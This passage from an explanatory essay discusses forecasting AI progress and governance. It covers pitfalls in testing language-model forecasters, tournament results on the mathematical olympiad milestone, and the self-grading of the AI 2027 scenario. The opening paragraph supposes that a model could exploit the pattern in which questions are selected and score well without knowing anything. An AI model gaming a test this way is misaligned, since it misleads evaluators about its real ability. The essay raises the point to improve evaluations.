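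Search tools can undo this precaution. Paleka and colleagues warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) that searches restricted to old dates can still return later information, for instance because a site has updated an old page. They also warn that the choice of questions can reveal the answers. If a test compiled in 2027 includes only questions that already have answers, and one is whether an event will happen by the end of 2028, the answer must be yes, because a no could not be confirmed until the deadline. A model could use this pattern to score well without knowing anything about the subject.

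### Forecasts that have come due

Some forecasts about AI are now old enough to check. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting methods, ran a tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. One question was when an AI system would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025. The institute's review found that the superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance by 2025, and the experts 8.6%.

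Those forecasts score 0.95 and 0.84. One surprise proves little, for the same reason that one treaty would. But both groups also underestimated progress on other AI tests, including the MATH benchmark of mathematics problems. These errors were not independent, since the same advances in language models raised several scores, but they were all in the same direction.

The tournament doesn't show whether using past cases made forecasts more or less accurate. Participants could use base rates, and many superforecasters habitually do, but nobody required them to code a common set of cases or to record a starting figure before adjusting it. A forecaster in 2022 would have been misled by relying on the slow progress on earlier AI tests, and might have done better by looking for cases in which progress sped up. The institute has since set up a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, but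 many of its questions run to 2030 or beyond, so its forecasts can't be fully scored for years.

The AI Futures Project based its scenario *AI 2027* on trends such as METR's time horizon, on tabletop exercises and on comments from experts, rather than on a coded set of past cases. In February 2026 the project graded its predictions for 2025 and concluded that the measurable quantities had advanced at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. It had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, to reach 85% by the middle of 2025, but the actual score was about 75%.

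At 65% of the expected pace, a development that the scenario placed a year ahead would take about 18 months. That is a respectable result for a scenario that many critics considered wildly fast. It is also better than the tournament's result on AI progress, but the comparison is unfair to both because the tournament asked for probabilities three years ahead, while the first grades for *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, covered less than nine months. *AI 2027* also described a single path, with no probabilities to score, and its authors judged for themselves which qualitative predictions had come true. Most forecasters don't publish grades at all, but these would be more convincing if an outsider had assigned them using criteria written in advance.

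Forecasts of AI laws and treaties have a much smaller track record. Platforms such as Metaculus score individual questions about bills and agreements, but those scores don't separate people who consulted past cases from people who followed the news. The better evidence for case-based methods still comes from outside AI, from Green and Armstrong's test on conflicts and from the model of political instability. Both sets of researchers could check their forecasts against outcomes within a few years. A forecaster of AI governance could build the same kind of record from the dozens of state laws and company pledges that come due each year, as long as they write down the base rate, each likelihood ratio and the final figure before the result is known.
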